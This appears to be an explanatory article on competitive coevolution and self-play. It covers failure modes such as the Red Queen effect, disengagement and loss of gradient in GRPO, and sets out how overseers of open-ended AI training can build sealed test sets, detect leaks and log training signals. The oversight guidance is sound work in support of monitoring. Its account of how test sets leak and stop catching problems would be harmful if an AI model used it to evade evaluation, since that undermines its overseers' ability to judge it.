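# Known failures of competitive coevolution and how to oversee open-ended AI training

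## Coevolution, self-play and open-ended training

Competitive coevolution trains computer programs by scoring each one on how it does against others that are also in training. The idea comes from biology, where predators and prey shape each other's evolution, and computer scientists have used it since the early 1990s to design algorithms, robots and game players. Developers of language models now use a related method, in which a model invents tasks and trains on solving them.

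Competitive coevolution and self-play are attractive because opponents provide harder training tasks as they improve, so nobody has to design those tasks. But scores against changing opponents are hard to interpret, and they can look healthy while a run is going badly wrong. Whoever oversees the run has to work out from the outside whether it is making progress or failing.

### Evolution with a fixed yardstick

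An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, each encoded as a string of symbols. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on how coevolution fails, describes the usual procedure. The program generates a first population at random and computes each candidate's fitness, a number that measures how well it does the job. It then picks parents, favouring the fitter candidates. It creates offspring by splicing two parents' strings together and occasionally changing a symbol at random, then replaces the old population with them. The program repeats these steps until it finds a solution or runs out of time.

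Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried this on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions, each of which compares the items in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The aim is to sort every input with as few comparisons as possible. For 16 items, the best known design had improved from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 63, then 62, then 60 in 1969. Twice in that period, people thought the current record was the best possible.

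Hillis scored each network by the share of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly, and bred only from the better half. His populations held 65,536 networks and ran for up to 5,000 generations. He started every network with the 32 opening comparisons that most of the good human designs have in common. The best resulting network needed 65 comparisons, the same number as the design from 1962.

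He put this down to two things. One was local optima, solutions that every small change makes worse. A few decent networks took over the population early, and little changed after that. The other was that the tests were too easy. After the first few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the scores hardly separated good networks from mediocre ones.

### Opponents that also evolve

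To remedy this, Hillis let the tests evolve too. He added a second population, which he called parasites, to the same grid as the sorting networks. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, and its score was the number of those inputs that the network at its grid position failed to sort. A lower score for the parasite meant a higher score for the network.

Adding parasites dealt with both problems. When a mediocre network became common, parasites that exposed its flaw multiplied, and the network lost its advantage. Runs with a fixed fitness measure tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands. And since the surviving parasites were mostly hard tests, a handful per generation was enough. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, four fewer than without parasites and one more than the human record.

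Hillis's experiment is limited evidence that coevolution works, because it compares two best results on a single problem, with half of each solution supplied in advance. It still made the method popular. According to Cartlidge, Hillis ran a complete check on the top network of each generation, so he could see whether his networks were really improving. A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort anything, so this check takes only 2^16, or 65,536, inputs for 16 items. Most people who have copied the method since have had no such check.

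Designs with two populations usually pit tests against solutions, or attacks against defences in network security, to use the terms of O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020) in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*. A single population can also coevolve if its members compete with each other. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control systems of simulated creatures together by having them compete in pairs for a common resource. The results included creatures that walked, swam and hopped.

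In either design, the designer has to choose who plays whom. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that with N members on each side, giving each member one contest requires on the order of N contests, while having every member play every opponent requires on the order of N². With 25 members on each side, that is 25 contests versus 625. Most designers choose a number in between and accept that the scores are noisy estimates, since two members of the same population may have faced quite different opponents.

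### Self-play and invented tasks

In self-play, a model trains against current or past copies of itself, or plays two opposed roles. The boundary between self-play and coevolution is loose. Benford and Lehre, in *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, count coevolutionary algorithms among the methods that train by self-play. An early success was TD-Gammon, a 1992 program that became one of the best backgammon players in the world by playing itself. Researchers suspected for some time that backgammon was especially suited to self-play, because the dice keep pushing players into positions they would not have chosen. Self-play has since produced programs well beyond human strength at chess and Go, which have no dice.

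Whether self-play works depends a good deal on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, argue that it produces stronger and stronger agents when the game is roughly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A can be expected to beat C. This breaks down in games like rock-paper-scissors, where it is unclear which opponents an agent should get stronger against.

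When competition works, it produces an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges generated by the training process rather than by a human designer. The term comes from Joel Leibo and colleagues' 2019 paper *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They were worried about "the problem problem", by which they meant that learning algorithms had become good enough that the supply of interesting problems was the bottleneck. They suggested that groups of learners can supply the problems, because one agent's solution changes the situation for all the others and so gives them a new task. They cautioned that the tasks get more complex over time only under some conditions, which are not guaranteed to hold.

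Pagie and Mitchell give a clear example, from evolution rather than self-play, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*. They evolved simple rules for updating a row of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The goal was for every cell to end up showing the digit that was in the majority at the start. The first rules to evolve always gave the same answer and were right about half the time. Later rules treated a solid block of one digit as a sign of the majority, which raised accuracy to between 55% and 72%. The starting rows used as tests were also evolving, and they acquired deceptive blocks, such as a run of 1s in a row that was mostly 0s. The shortcut failed on those rows, and more sophisticated rules took over.

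Pagie and Mitchell also compared coevolving tests with freshly generated random tests, a comparison Hillis's paper lacks. The sophisticated rules appeared in 86 of 100 runs with coevolving tests and in 2 of 100 with random tests. Some of that gap may exist because the block shortcut did fairly well on the random tests. The evolved test strings later exploited quirks of the better rules, and Pagie and Mitchell present evidence that this could make those rules less general.

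In the language-model version, one model (or one role of a model), the proposer, generates problems for another, the solver. The proposer might write a short program and an input for it. A computer runs the program and records the output, which the solver has to predict from the program and the input. In a common design, the proposer receives the most reward for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

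The proposer does roughly the same job as Hillis's parasites. The parasites could not pose a meaningless test, because every list of 16 items has a correct order, but a language model can easily write a puzzle that has no answer or mark a right answer wrong. Developers therefore use a filter, called a data gate, to decide which generated tasks enter the training pool. This kind of training is often called open-ended, which loosely means that it keeps producing things that are new and that an observer can still learn from.

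### Relative fitness and the Red Queen effect

Hillis's complete check and his parasites' scores measured different things. In *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, Richter (2014) distinguishes objective fitness, which depends only on the candidate, from relative fitness, which he calls subjective and which also depends on the opponents that happened to evaluate the candidate. Those opponents are changing too. Only relative fitness drives the training. Outside toy problems, objective fitness can only be estimated, typically with a held-out test, whose tasks or opponents are never used in training or selection.

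Cartlidge gives the example of A-level pass rates in England and Wales, which had risen for 21 years in a row when he was writing. Some people concluded that the students were getting better, others that the exams were getting easier. The pass rate could not show who was right, because the exams had been changing along with the teaching. He proposed a fixed, secret exam that a small group of students would sit every year.

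The general phenomenon is called the Red Queen effect. Real change doesn't show up in relative scores because the opponents change too. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's chess piece, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed it in 1973 to explain why species in a given group seem to go extinct at a constant rate however long they have had to adapt. Each species' gain is a loss for its neighbours, which adapt in turn. Pagie and Mitchell use "Red Queen dynamics" more narrowly, for an oscillation in which the test strings swing between mostly 0s and mostly 1s while the rules swing between always outputting 0 and always outputting 1.

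If every member of a single population plays every other member and there are no draws, the average win rate is exactly one half in every generation, whether the members are beginners or champions, because each win is another member's loss. With two populations, the win rate changes only when their relative strength changes. A flat win rate can therefore occur while both populations improve, stagnate, cycle, or decline.

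### The numbers game

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, built a toy world in which all of this is visible. In their numbers game an individual simply is a number, and its objective fitness is that number. Noble, in *Co-evolutionary Design II*, gives the settings: whole numbers from 0 to 100, two populations of 25, and a score for each individual from contests with 15 members of the other population. The larger number wins. In Richter's notation, with μ opponents s₁ to s_μ in the sample, the relative fitness of x is

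f(x) = (1/μ) × Σ score(x, sᵢ), where score(x, sᵢ) is 1 if x is larger than sᵢ and 0 otherwise.

That is the share of sampled opponents that x beats. Coevolution can fail at this task, even though an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that uses the number itself as fitness solves it easily.

Here is one round with two populations of four, in which everybody meets all four opponents.

| Side | Number | Opponents beaten | Relative fitness |
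|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 12 | none | 0 |
| Blue | 15 | 13, 14 | 0.5 |
| Blue | 17 | 13, 14 | 0.5 |
| Blue | 20 | 13, 14, 18, 19 | 1 |
| Red | 13 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Red | 14 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Red | 18 | 12, 15, 17 | 0.75 |
| Red | 19 | 12, 15, 17 | 0.75 |

The blue 17 is better than the blue 15, but both score 0.5 because no red number lies between them. Suppose the top two on each side survive, a coin toss breaks the tie in favour of the 17, and each survivor leaves two offspring that differ from it by 1 or 2. The next generation might be 16, 18, 19 and 22 for blue and 17, 17, 20 and 21 for red. The average number has risen from 16 to 18.75 on both sides, but the average win rate is still 0.5.

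If the two generations had come in the opposite order, both sides would have got worse with the same win rates. Such a decline can happen. In the version Cartlidge describes, each individual is a string of 100 binary digits and its number is the count of 1s, so random changes without selection pull a population back towards 50.

Richter also works out when relative fitness can be trusted. If the sample is large and the opponents are spread evenly over the whole range, the share of opponents an individual beats comes to match its objective value, so an individual with a value of 70 beats about 70% of them. But selection tends to crowd the opponents into a narrow band. An individual with a value of 50 can then beat everyone in one generation and nobody in a later one. Noble reports that the game still behaves well when each individual faces 15 opponents, and both populations climb to the maximum.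 When each faces only one, the populations periodically disengage.

In two further versions of the game, each individual is a vector of ten numbers, and the goal is for all of them to be high. In the first version, the dimension on which the two players differ most decides the contest. With three dimensions, for example, (9, 2, 2) and (4, 6, 6) differ by 5, 4 and 4, so the first dimension decides and (9, 2, 2) wins, even though the winner's total is 13 and the loser's is 16. In the second version, the dimension on which the players differ least decides, which can make the results circular.

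### How runs fail, and what the overseer decides

Most of the known failures have a counterpart in these games. Disengagement occurs when one side always wins, so every member of a population scores the same and selection has nothing to act on. It is the most common cause of a loss of gradient, the disappearance of score differences that could guide learning. Cycling is a return to abandoned strategies even though each step looks like an improvement. One cause is intransitivity, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Forgetting is the loss of an ability to beat opponents that a learner once beat. In a mediocre stable state, both sides settle into poor play that neither has an incentive to leave, as when two populations of chess players throw every game they play as Black and share the wins equally. Overspecialisation is improvement on only the few weaknesses that current opponents test,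 like a tennis player who learns only to hit harder.

Richter attributes cycling, overspecialisation and disengagement to the same uncertainty about whether progress in relative fitness is also progress in objective fitness. Two other problems have different causes. Language models that invent their own tasks can be rewarded on tasks that are invalid or wrongly marked. In runaway growth, a training run increases capability faster than overseers can test it and respond.

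At any point in a run, the overseer can continue, correct, pause or stop. Continuing is right if the learners are improving, but if they are not, it wastes computing time or does worse harm. Correcting means changing something inside the loop, such as who plays whom, whether old opponents come back, or how strict the data gate is. Pausing means freezing the learners and keeping saved copies while somebody tests them from outside. The win rate alone is not a good basis for choosing among these options. A healthy run in which both sides improve together can have the same flat win rate as a stalled one, and a rising win rate may only mean that the other side is getting worse. The overseer should therefore choose an outside measure before training starts, because one picked halfway through is easily chosen to fit what the run has already produced.

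## Deciding what will count as progress

An overseer setting up an outside measure has to decide which opponents or tasks to test the learners on, and how to judge from the results which learner is better. A match between two learners isn't enough to show which is better. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) imagines a learner A that beats every opponent except Z, while Z loses to everyone except A. Z wins their match, but few people would want a training run to end with Z.

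Miconi finds it striking that most early work on coevolution never stated what better performance meant. Popovici and colleagues write in the handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* that without an explicit measure, it is hard even to judge whether a coevolutionary algorithm is progressing. Reasonable measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same run, so the measure has to be chosen before training.

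### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress. In each, a new learner does better than its ancestor against the same opponents. Progress is local if those opponents are the current ones, historical if they are all the opponents the run has produced so far, and global if they are all possible opponents.

Here are invented win rates for two runs that have reached generation 200. In each run, the current learner and a saved copy from generation 100 play the same three groups of opponents.

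| Run | Learner | Current opponents | All opponents met so far | Opponents never met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Generation 100 | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| A | Generation 200 | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| B | Generation 100 | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| B | Generation 200 | 65% | 75% | 50% |

Run A has made only local progress. The new learner has adapted to its opponents' current strategies but can no longer counter their earlier ones. Run B has also made historical progress, since the new learner does better against everything the run has produced. But it does worse against opponents from outside the run, perhaps because the opponents in run B all resemble each other and the learner has specialised in beating that kind of opponent.

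Selection produces local progress directly. A designer can also select for historical progress by keeping an archive of past champions as opponents. Nobody can do the same for global progress, because that would require opponents nobody has found yet. The table's last column is therefore always an estimate from a sample.

Something like run B has happened in practice. Miconi describes a 1998 experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predator and prey robots, with and without an archive of past champions. Robots evolved with the archive were better at beating their own ancestors, but in some conditions they lost to robots evolved without it. As the archive grew, each new opponent made up a smaller share of the test, so training came to resemble evolution against a fixed and rather narrow set of opponents.

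For a language model that invents its own tasks, the three columns would be the tasks the proposer writes now, all the tasks it has written so far, and tasks from other sources. A solver could improve on every task its proposer has written and still get worse at the work its developers want it to do.

### Three ways to pick a winner

The other decision is how to combine the results. Sevan Ficici, who worked on coevolution theory, introduced the term "solution concept" for a rule that divides the candidates into solutions and non-solutions. Three such rules are common, and they can disagree even in a very small game. In the invented game below, each cell shows how often the row player beats the column player.

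| | Steady | Bully | Trickster | Novice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 53.75% |
| Bully | 45% | 50% | 40% | 100% | 58.75% |
| Trickster | 45% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 51.25% |
| Novice | 45% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 36.25% |

Bully has the best average score, also called maximum expected utility, because it beats Novice by a wide margin. Most people mean a higher average when they say "better", and it is easy to compute. This criterion makes sense when the test opponents resemble the ones the learner will meet in use, but the winner depends on which players are in the table. Without Novice, Steady would have the best average.

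Pareto dominance treats every opponent as a separate test. One player dominates another by doing at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Steady dominates Novice, but nobody dominates Steady, Bully or Trickster, so this rule keeps all three. It protects specialists like Trickster, who has the best result against Bully but would look mediocre on average. But the rule often eliminates too few candidates. Miconi reports that in some experiments by Ficici and Jordan Pollack, over 75% of all the candidates the search had explored were undominated.

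Some games need far fewer tests than they appear to. In *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, Jaśkowski and Krawiec give the example of a tiny version of the matchstick game Nim with 144 strategies. Merging strategies that always get the same results leaves six for the first player and nine for the second. Four of these nine, used as tests, are enough to reproduce every dominance relation among the first player's six. The four tests form two scales, one with three tests of increasing difficulty and one with a single test. An overseer can likewise check a large set of tests and drop those that only repeat what others measure.

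In a symmetric game like this one, a strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy does better against it than a copy of itself does. Here that strategy is Steady, since every other player wins only 45% of its games against it. An equilibrium strategy is the natural choice when an adversary can study the learner and pick the most damaging opponent. But Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, point out that equilibrium strategies do not necessarily perform well, and Steady wins little from weak players. Many games also have no equilibrium in a single strategy. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, so an overseer might have to keep several models and pick one at random for each game.

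Ficici showed that the solution concept also affects whether the best solution a coevolutionary algorithm has reported so far keeps improving during a run. With Nash equilibrium, a solution that has been replaced as the best never becomes the best again, as long as the algorithm never discards any information. With the best average score, it can. Suppose a run has found Steady, Bully and Trickster, and Steady leads. When Novice appears, Bully takes the lead. If two more opponents then appear that play exactly like Trickster, Steady leads again, with 54.2% against Bully's 52.5%, although neither Steady nor Bully has changed.

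That guarantee takes a lot of memory and computation, because the algorithm must keep every past opponent and compare old and new learners against all of them. Miconi thinks the average may still be worth using because it is simple. For most language-model tasks, an average is probably the right starting point, since there is often no adversary choosing the next question. The overseer can borrow from Pareto dominance by also requiring that performance not fall by more than an agreed amount in any category of task.

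### Experiments with predator and prey robots

Simione and Nolfi studied whether coevolution could keep producing global progress over a long period. They evolved simulated wheeled robots in a square arena with three-metre sides. A predator scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for touching the prey sooner, and the prey scored 1 minus the predator's score. Each population had 80 members.

Their generalist algorithm works in phases. It picks 10 robots from one population and evolves them for 100 generations against 10 varied opponents from the other. Then it tests the 10 evolved robots and the original 80 against all 80 opponents, and keeps the best 80 of the 90. This selection tends to remove changes that help against the 10 training opponents but hurt against the other 70. In the control condition, every robot faced all 80 opponents throughout, which left no separate opponents for a second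 check.

Each condition had five runs of 150,000 generations. Every 10,000 generations, Simione and Nolfi tested the robots against opponents from earlier and later in the same run. With the generalist algorithm, predators from the final generation scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only about 0.25 against prey from their own generation. Prey scored about 0.9 against old predators and 0.75 against current ones. The control condition showed no sustained historical or global progress.

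The Red Queen effect hid the predators' improvement: their average score against their contemporaries fell over the run.

Simione and Nolfi measured global progress by scoring robots against opponents from the final generation, which earlier robots had never met. By this measure, predators improved until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. This is weaker evidence than a test against unrelated opponents, since the final opponents descend from the ones the robots trained against. The 70 extra opponents are not a held-out test either, because results against them decide which robots survive. However, robots from the generalist runs did significantly better against opponents from the control runs than against opponents from generalist runs, which suggests that the improvement was not confined to a single run.

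*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), from the same laboratory, compares a revised version of this method with three others on a similar task. Each method had 10 runs, each with a budget of 75 billion simulation steps. Each run's champions were the best predator and the best prey from its last 40 generations. Each of the 40 predator champions then played all 40 prey champions.

| Method | Source of training opponents | Average score of predator champions | Average score of prey champions |
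|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Past champions, chosen at random | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | An archive of up to 25,000, with weaker members removed | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | One archive shared by ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | The current population, with a second check against all 80 | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist champions were significantly better than those of every other method, both as predators and as prey. All four methods made global progress over the whole run, but only the Generalist method did so consistently from phase to phase. With the other methods, the robots got worse in some phases.

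The evidence is limited because it comes from one task, the laboratory that invented the Generalist method ran the comparison, and no condition trained only against current opponents with no safeguard. The methods also differ in other ways besides the second check. For example, the Generalist method maintains 80 parents on each side, while Archive has one. The scores of individual pairings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.4.

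Even good champions failed against some opponents. One Generalist predator was usually effective, but it spun harmlessly on the spot whenever it met a particular prey that moved back and forth. One such failure barely changes an average over 40 opponents, so the overseer should look at the worst results as well as the average.

### Building an outside reference set

A reference set is a sample of opponents and tasks used to represent everything the learner might face. The most obvious source of opponents is a separate training run. Miconi and Channon tried this in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, with virtual creatures that competed to end up closest to a cube. They took 50 champions from each of four populations in two runs and tested each champion against the 150 from the other three populations.

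Several champions had perfect records within their own run. Two of these beat nearly all 150 opponents, while others did much worse. One population had champions with perfect records, yet it performed worse overall than a population in the other run that had none. Nobody could have learned this from either run's results alone.

Opponents from separate runs may still share blind spots if the runs share a simulator, a starting model or a flawed scoring rule. It helps to vary the training method as well as the random seed, as the 2025 comparison did. For a language model, the set should also include tasks that the proposer did not help write, with answers that people or a reliable program have checked.

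The opponents should range from weak to strong. Richter's analysis of the numbers game shows that a group of opponents of similar strength can separate only learners near that strength. The opponents should also differ in what it takes to beat them. Simione and Nolfi arrange this in training with a method that an overseer could adapt for testing. They describe each opponent by its list of scores against all the learners, then group opponents with similar lists, so that two opponents that look different but lose to the same learners end up together. They take the strongest opponent from each group.

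The set also needs to be large enough to detect the improvement the overseer cares about. A win rate near 50%, measured over m independent contests, has a standard error of about 50/√m percentage points. With 100 contests per learner, that is 5 points, and the difference between two learners has a standard error of about 7 points. A 4-point improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 2,500 contests per learner, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.4 points. Replaying the same few opponents measures performance against them more precisely but doesn't show how the learner does against others.

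Before training, the overseer should write down the contents of the test set, the weight of each part, the solution concept and the smallest difference that will count as progress. The overseer should then run the first saved copy of the learner on the whole set. If it passes almost everything, the set is too easy.

### Wear, leaks and renewal

A reference set stops being useful when it no longer separates better learners from worse ones. This happened with Hillis's random tests, and it can happen with opponents from an old run. The remedy is to add harder tests or opponents before scores reach the ceiling, because a learner at the ceiling could be improving or declining without its score changing.

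Leaks are harder to notice. The most direct kind occurs when test tasks, or close copies of them, get into the training pool. A proposer that has seen a public benchmark may write near-duplicates of its questions without anyone intending it. The overseer can search the generated tasks for matching text but may miss reworded copies.

A test set can also leak when none of its tasks enter training. Suppose the overseer tests 20 equally good saved copies in 100 contests each and keeps the highest scorer. If the errors are independent, that copy's score will on average be about 9 points too high, because it was the luckiest of the 20. The same happens when developers adjust the data gate or the mutation rate until the test score rises. The test has then become part of selection, like the 70 extra opponents in Simione and Nolfi's method.

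One solution is to build two sets to the same specification. The overseer uses one for regular monitoring and for choosing between saved copies. Someone outside the training team keeps the other sealed until there is a major decision to make. If the learner's score rises on the monitoring set but not on the sealed one, the monitoring set has probably leaked or the developers have tuned to it.

A sealed test set loses some of its value each time its results influence training, so the overseer should replace it whenever that happens, after any known leak, or once most learners score close to the top or bottom. A few saved copies of earlier learners should then take both the old and the new test. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score means a worse learner or a harder test, which is the problem Cartlidge described with A-levels.

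### When to stop and which learner to keep

The newest learner is often not the best one. In one of Miconi and Channon's runs, an early champion could beat every opposing champion sampled from the whole run. A successor still replaced it by doing slightly better against the current opponent. The other population then found a counter-strategy that beat the successor. The old champion would have beaten that counter-strategy, but it would have been lost if nobody had saved a copy.

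Benford and Lehre (2025) write in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* that deciding when to stop a coevolutionary algorithm and what to extract from it is a major open problem. They prove results about the narrower question of whether an algorithm that has found a Nash equilibrium will keep it.

The definition uses two populations, "predators" and "prey", with λ members each, which can form λ² predator–prey pairs. The algorithm is γ-stable if, once at least a share γ of these pairs is at the equilibrium, the share is extremely likely to stay above γ for a very long time. Specifically, the chance of it falling to γ or below within e^(δλ) generations must be at most e^(−δλ), for some positive constant δ that does not depend on λ. A stable algorithm therefore becomes far more reliable as the populations grow.

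Whether an algorithm is stable depends on how much it mutates the offspring. Let q be the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged. For standard kinds of mutation on long strings of 0s and 1s, and a game with a single equilibrium, Benford and Lehre prove that no method of selecting parents is γ-stable if q is below γ. This is because even if selection picked the equilibrium pair every time, only about a fraction q of the new pairs would still be at the equilibrium after mutation.

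Real selection methods need gentler mutation than that. One of the algorithms they analyse draws two predator–prey pairs at random. It keeps the first pair if each member does at least as well against its partner as its counterpart from the second pair would, and otherwise keeps the second. For games with a single strict equilibrium, where either side loses by switching alone, this algorithm is γ-stable if q is greater than

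q₀(γ) = 1 / (3√γ − 2γ)².

For γ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.8. If both sides mutate at the same rate, about 89% of the offspring on each side must be exact copies of their parents. This much copying protects the equilibrium but slows the search for anything new. When γ is 0.25 or less, the formula gives a threshold of 1 or more, so there is no guarantee, and a run that has just found its first copy of the equilibrium falls in this range.

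Benford and Lehre also tested two algorithms on three games with known equilibria, using populations of 10,000 and 25 runs for each setting. The observed boundary between keeping and losing the equilibrium always fell between their theoretical limits. The settings of a run can therefore make it lose a good solution it has already found, which is a reason to store copies of good solutions outside the populations. These results do not carry over directly to neural networks trained by gradient descent, and they do not show how to recognise an equilibrium in an unsolved game.

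To choose what to extract, Benford and Lehre use a worst-case rule in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each learner's score is its worst result against any current opponent, and the rule picks the learner with the best score on each side. If both halves of a single strict equilibrium are in the populations, the rule always picks them. If they aren't, it may pick a learner whose weakness no current opponent exploits. An overseer can reduce that risk by applying the rule, or whichever solution concept was agreed beforehand, to all saved copies on the monitoring set, and then testing only the selected copy on the sealed set.

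Deciding when to stop is harder, because slow progress looks like no progress over a short period. In Simione and Nolfi's experiment, predators from generation 80,000 were significantly better than those from generation 30,000, but not significantly better than those from generation 40,000. A comparison over 10,000 or 20,000 generations could easily have led someone to stop too early. The overseer should work out in advance how many generations apart saved copies must be for the test to detect the smallest worthwhile improvement, and should only conclude that progress has stopped by comparing copies at least that far apart.

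## Checking for disengagement and loss of gradient

A run can stall because its learners can't improve further, or because their scores no longer differ enough to guide training. The second problem, called loss of gradient, usually comes from disengagement, in which one side always wins. Unlike most failures of coevolution, disengagement shows clearly in the training scores. It is hard to reverse, so the overseer needs to notice it early.

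### How selection stops working

Suppose that in the numbers game, where the larger number wins, the blue population runs from 40 to 50 and the red from 45 to 60. The blues' scores differ only against the weakest reds, those between 45 and 50, because every blue loses to the rest. These reds also have the lowest scores on their own side, so they leave few offspring. As Cartlidge points out, ordinary selection removes the opponents that keep the two sides engaged. Soon every red is larger than every blue. All the blues then score 0 and all the reds score 1, so selection picks parents at random.

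Ability then drifts, usually downwards. Take Cartlidge's 100-digit strings, where an individual's number n is its count of 1s. If each digit mutates with probability m, and a mutated digit becomes a 1 with probability β, the expected number after one generation without selection is

n + m(100β − n).

The population therefore moves toward 100β, and its distance from that value is multiplied by 1 − m each generation. With m = 0.03 and β = 0.5, a population that had reached 90 would fall back to about 70 after 23 generations.

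Disengagement is more likely when players face too few opponents, as in the one-opponent runs of *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*. Suppose one blue can beat 20% of the reds and another 10%. If each plays a single contest, they tie 74% of the time, and the weaker one comes out ahead 8% of the time. If each plays 15, the chance that neither wins any is below 1%. This suggests that a small sample weakens selection most on the side that is already falling behind.

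Cartlidge distinguishes this from full disengagement, in which the learners would score the same against any selection of current opponents. The overseer can tell which has occurred by freezing the learners and scoring them against every current opponent. If their scores differ, a larger sample of opponents will help. Cartlidge found that larger samples and larger populations make disengagement rarer but do not eliminate it.

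### Experiments with one side favoured

Disengagement is more likely when one side has the easier job. In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock created this imbalance between two populations, hosts and parasites. Each host had one string of 100 digits. Each parasite had two, and a position counted towards its total if either string had a 1 there. Mutation alone would take the hosts to about 50 and the parasites to about 75. In a typical run, both sides improved quickly, then disengaged from about generation 75 to generation 450 and fell back to those baselines. When the parasites had three strings, the two sides disengaged almost at once and stayed that way.

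In his thesis, Cartlidge used a mutation bias instead. A mutated digit became a 1 50% of the time in hosts and either 75% or 90% of the time in parasites. Each population had 25 members, and each individual faced five opponents. With the 75% bias, a typical run disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations. With the 90% bias, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered.

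He also tested hosts against fresh random numbers in each generation, with no coevolution. These hosts hovered around 60. Most of the random numbers were above or below all the hosts and so didn't distinguish between them, but the few in between created a weak, steady selection pressure. Hosts in a coevolutionary run that stayed engaged did about 30 points better than this. Disengaged hosts did about 10 points worse, so a disengaged run can be worse than having no evolving opponents.

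Equal scores can mean that training has succeeded. Once every sorting network in a population sorts every list, all the test lists score the same because none of them exposes an error. Scores can also be equal because the proposer can no longer set problems hard enough for the solver, and only an outside measure can distinguish the two cases.

### The same problem in language models

Many systems that train language models on invented tasks use group-based reinforcement learning. The solver makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, use a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It converts each attempt's reward r into an advantage,

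A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all attempts score alike, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the task.

Suppose an attempt earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the solver is right with probability p. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The chance that all G independent attempts score alike is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For 16 attempts this gives:

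| Chance of solving the task | Reward variance | Uninformative groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 85% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 98% |

The figures are the same for very hard tasks, so a solver that succeeds 1% of the time gets no gradient from 85% of its groups. Making 64 attempts per group instead of 16 reduces that share to 53% but takes four times the compute.

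The remaining groups can be misleading. At p = 0.99, a typical informative group has 15 right answers and one wrong one. The wrong answer gets an advantage of about −3.9, and each right answer gets about +0.26. If the checker mistakenly marked that one answer wrong, training pushes strongly against a correct answer. As a solver masters its tasks, marking errors can become a large part of its training signal.

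When all of a solver's groups are uninformative, every advantage is zero, and the only term left in the GRPO objective that Chu and colleagues use is the penalty for moving away from a reference model. That penalty pulls the solver back towards the reference, whereas the bit strings drift because they are mutated at random.

The gradient can also disappear because the evaluator is too weak. J-Zero includes open-ended tasks such as creative writing, so a third model, the Judge, scores the answers. When Chu and colleagues froze the Judge, the solver matched the full system for three rounds and then levelled off. They think the solver had reached the limit of the Judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Such fine-grained scores bunch together but rarely tie exactly, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences, including noise.

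### What to log

For pass-or-fail tasks, the most direct measure is the share of groups in which every attempt scored the same. The overseer should log all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because a rise in all-right groups means the tasks have become too easy, while a rise in all-wrong groups means they are too hard, impossible or wrongly marked. For tasks with a Judge, the equivalent measure is the standard deviation of the scores in each group before GRPO rescales them.

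The average solve rate can hide a loss of gradient. If the solver always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half, the average is a healthy-looking 50%, but every group is uninformative. A histogram of per-task solve rates shows the problem.

When two populations compete, the overseer can also track the win-rate imbalance,

δ = |σ_A − σ_B|,

where σ_A and σ_B are the average win rates of the two sides. It is 0 when they are evenly matched and 1 when one side wins everything. A steady rise is a useful early warning, but a low value proves little. If half the parasites are above every host and the other half below, both sides average 50% and δ is 0, yet every host has the same underlying win rate. The overseer therefore also needs the spread of scores within each population.

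Some of that spread in scores may be due to which opponents each learner happened to face. A simple check is to score the same frozen learners against two independent samples of opponents. If the two rankings are unrelated, selection is close to random, even if the scores vary widely.

The last thing to log is the share of proposed tasks that are usable, meaning that they pass the data gate and the solver gets them right some of the time. In gated self-play, the supply of usable tasks can shrink as training goes on, and a system that generates tasks until its training pool is full can hide a fall in their share. The log should therefore record how many tasks the proposer wrote for each one that entered training.

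### Holding back the stronger side

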